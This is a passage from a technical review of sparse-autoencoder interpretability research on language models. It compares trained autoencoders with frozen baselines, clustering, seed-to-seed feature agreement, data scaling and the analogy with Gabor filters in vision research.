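The limit of 0.8 came from an observation about ordinary training. After the first 10% of training, one autoencoder explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions still had similarities of around 0.8 with their starting points. This is good evidence that reconstruction improves early, before the directions have moved far. But training can still fit a direction to the data a good deal better while its similarity to its starting point falls from 1 to 0.8.

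### What the fully frozen versions can do

A latent can be interpretable even if the decoder is frozen, because the interpretability score depends on when the latent is active. The encoder determines that, and in this baseline it is trained without constraints. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of interpretability, and only about 30% of the latents in that baseline scored above 0.7.

The encoder also matters for probing, but so does the number of latents. The test selects the best of 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some will follow almost any concept by chance. Learning makes more difference when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. The fully trained autoencoder then misclassifies about 15% of texts, compared with 20% for the frozen decoder, 27% for the frozen encoder and 28% for the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues consider these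 gaps modest, though the soft-frozen decoder makes nearly twice as many errors as the fully trained autoencoder.

The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 on Gemma is not far above that. On Llama, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.533, and the three baselines in the first table scored between 0.49 and 0.52. All four Llama scores are so close to 0.5 that their similarity is weak evidence about whether learned features matter.

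The autoencoders differed more clearly in reconstruction on Llama, where the fully trained one explained 80.5% of the variance, the soft-frozen decoder 69.9%, and the two fully frozen versions less than 43%.

The editing test also requires training to choose which latent values to transfer. A successful edit shows that a suitable group of latents exists, not that each latent in it represents a separate concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the autoencoders themselves. The frozen versions support that criticism most strongly for single-latent probing, and much less for reconstruction.

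### Clustering and other simple rivals

K-means also works on a language model's activations, where it resembles an autoencoder with one active latent. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, with about as many clusters as an autoencoder has latents, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic sparse autoencoders with many active latents explained a comparable share, but better autoencoders often exceeded 90%.

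These figures are corrected; the original ones went up to 90% because they used a different definition of explained variance. The researcher who ran the experiment did not take the corrected result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, and warned that the autoencoders in the comparison might be weak. In another researcher's quick check on GPT-2, 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, while an autoencoder with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

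An unchecked run on random data also gave 70 to 85%. This can't be right if the data were Gaussian with equal variance in all 512 dimensions, because information theory limits 16,384 clusters to explaining about 4% of the variance. A high figure for k-means therefore suggests that activations have some structure. They might fall into clusters, or most of their variance might lie in a few directions, but neither would show that they are sums of sparse features. The clusters looked coherent on a quick inspection, but nobody in this exchange scored them.

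An early comparison from 2023 was more favourable to sparse autoencoders. Researchers scored 40 to 150 features of each kind from Pythia-70M, using the original, correlation-based version of the auto-interpretability score. In one layer's internal units, the autoencoder's features scored higher than single units, random directions, PCA and ICA. They kept this advantage without their learned thresholds, and adding thresholds to the random directions didn't noticeably improve their scores. In the residual stream, the autoencoder's features had a main score no higher than that of single units, but they did better when the researchers scored the most active passages and the random passages separately.

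This fits the later results quite well. Random directions with thresholds are much like a frozen encoder, which also gave mostly poor interpretability scores. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which none of the 2023 rivals had.

### Different seeds, different features

If autoencoders recover features that are really there, two training runs on the same activations should produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

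Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, although TopK did best in the test with 3,200 known features.

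Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones were also readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, yet its similarity with its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. A reader who saw this latent could not tell that another run might miss it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that we should not treat the result as a complete list of the features a model uses.

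The features that do recur across seeds are evidence of real learning. If two latents start from unrelated random directions and move towards the same useful direction, each needs a similarity of about 0.84 with that direction for the two to reach 0.7 with each other. Each can then have a similarity of at most 0.55 with its own starting point. Soft-frozen latents could reach only 0.36 with each other, and completely frozen decoders with different seeds would have almost no features in common. Trained autoencoders therefore partly pass the test of seed agreement, while the frozen-decoder baselines fail it by construction. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as Korznikov and colleagues used, so we can't assume that the directions moved equally far in both studies.

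Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the usual scores can level off with much less training data than the features need to stabilize. They compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. But only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

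Latents that differ between seeds are not necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable features fell into the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. Perhaps the runs find the same subspace but different axes within it, as can happen in PCA when several components have equal variance. The unstable features also contributed little to reconstruction, which would explain why the training objective doesn't determine which axes are learned.

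### Features that recur across data and sizes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest recent case that many features are stable. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of sparse features, and prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder too small to represent them all will find the most frequent ones. A larger autoencoder should then keep those features and add rarer ones. Autoencoders trained on different texts should share the features that are frequent in both.

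They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched. For PCA, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%.

This theory predicts that a small autoencoder will find mainly the frequent features, which could explain some of the failures on artificial data. It can't explain all of them, because the autoencoders Korznikov and colleagues tested had as many latents as there were features, and three of the four types still missed more than 90% of the features.

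PCA is also a fairly weak rival, because a small change in the data can mix components of similar variance. K-means or ICA would have been a stronger comparison. The starting weights matter too. If two autoencoders begin with the same random directions and each direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start, corresponding latents will have a similarity of about 0.64 with each other, even if the autoencoders have learned nothing in common. That is close to the usual threshold of 0.7, so a comparison between autoencoders trained on different data needs different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that the autoencoders in a widely used collection for the Gemma 2 models all had the same seed, which could explain an earlier report of matching features in neighbouring layers.

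### How far the comparison with Gabor filters goes

The closest parallel to the frozen baselines in vision research is probably random whitening, which removed almost as much redundancy as ICA in Eichhorn and colleagues' comparison. Both kinds of study measured how much the learned directions add to a score, and they often added less than their appearance suggests. Both also show that an advantage can be small on one measure and large on another.

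Vision researchers could compare their filters with receptive fields that physiologists had already measured in V1, and Ringach used this comparison to show that ICA and sparse coding produced too few blobs. Language models have no agreed list of features for such a comparison. If a latent corresponds to no familiar concept, the autoencoder may have failed, or the model may use a concept that people don't have a word for. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial data, but then they have to assume what real features are like.

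Researchers can intervene directly on a language model by changing one latent, running the model again on the same text and seeing how its output changes. Experimenters have nothing like this control over thousands of cells in an animal's cortex. Intervening on a latent could therefore give much better evidence about it than resemblance ever gave about a filter. Researchers would need to compare the effect of changing the latent with the effects of changing random directions and of making no edit.

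Another difference is that Gabor-like filters recur under very different objectives, whereas many autoencoder latents do not recur even across seeds. But the standard for filters is looser. A filter counts as Gabor-like at any position, orientation or phase. Two Gabor filters in the same place that differ by a quarter of a cycle can have a cosine similarity of zero, so they would not match under the rule that Paulo and Belrose use. If we grouped latents as loosely, for example by counting any latent for legal abbreviations as a match, autoencoders might agree much more.

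The loose standard is reasonable for claims about what kinds of feature a model tends to have. It is not enough for monitoring or changing a model through one particular latent, because that depends on the latent's exact direction and on when it is active.
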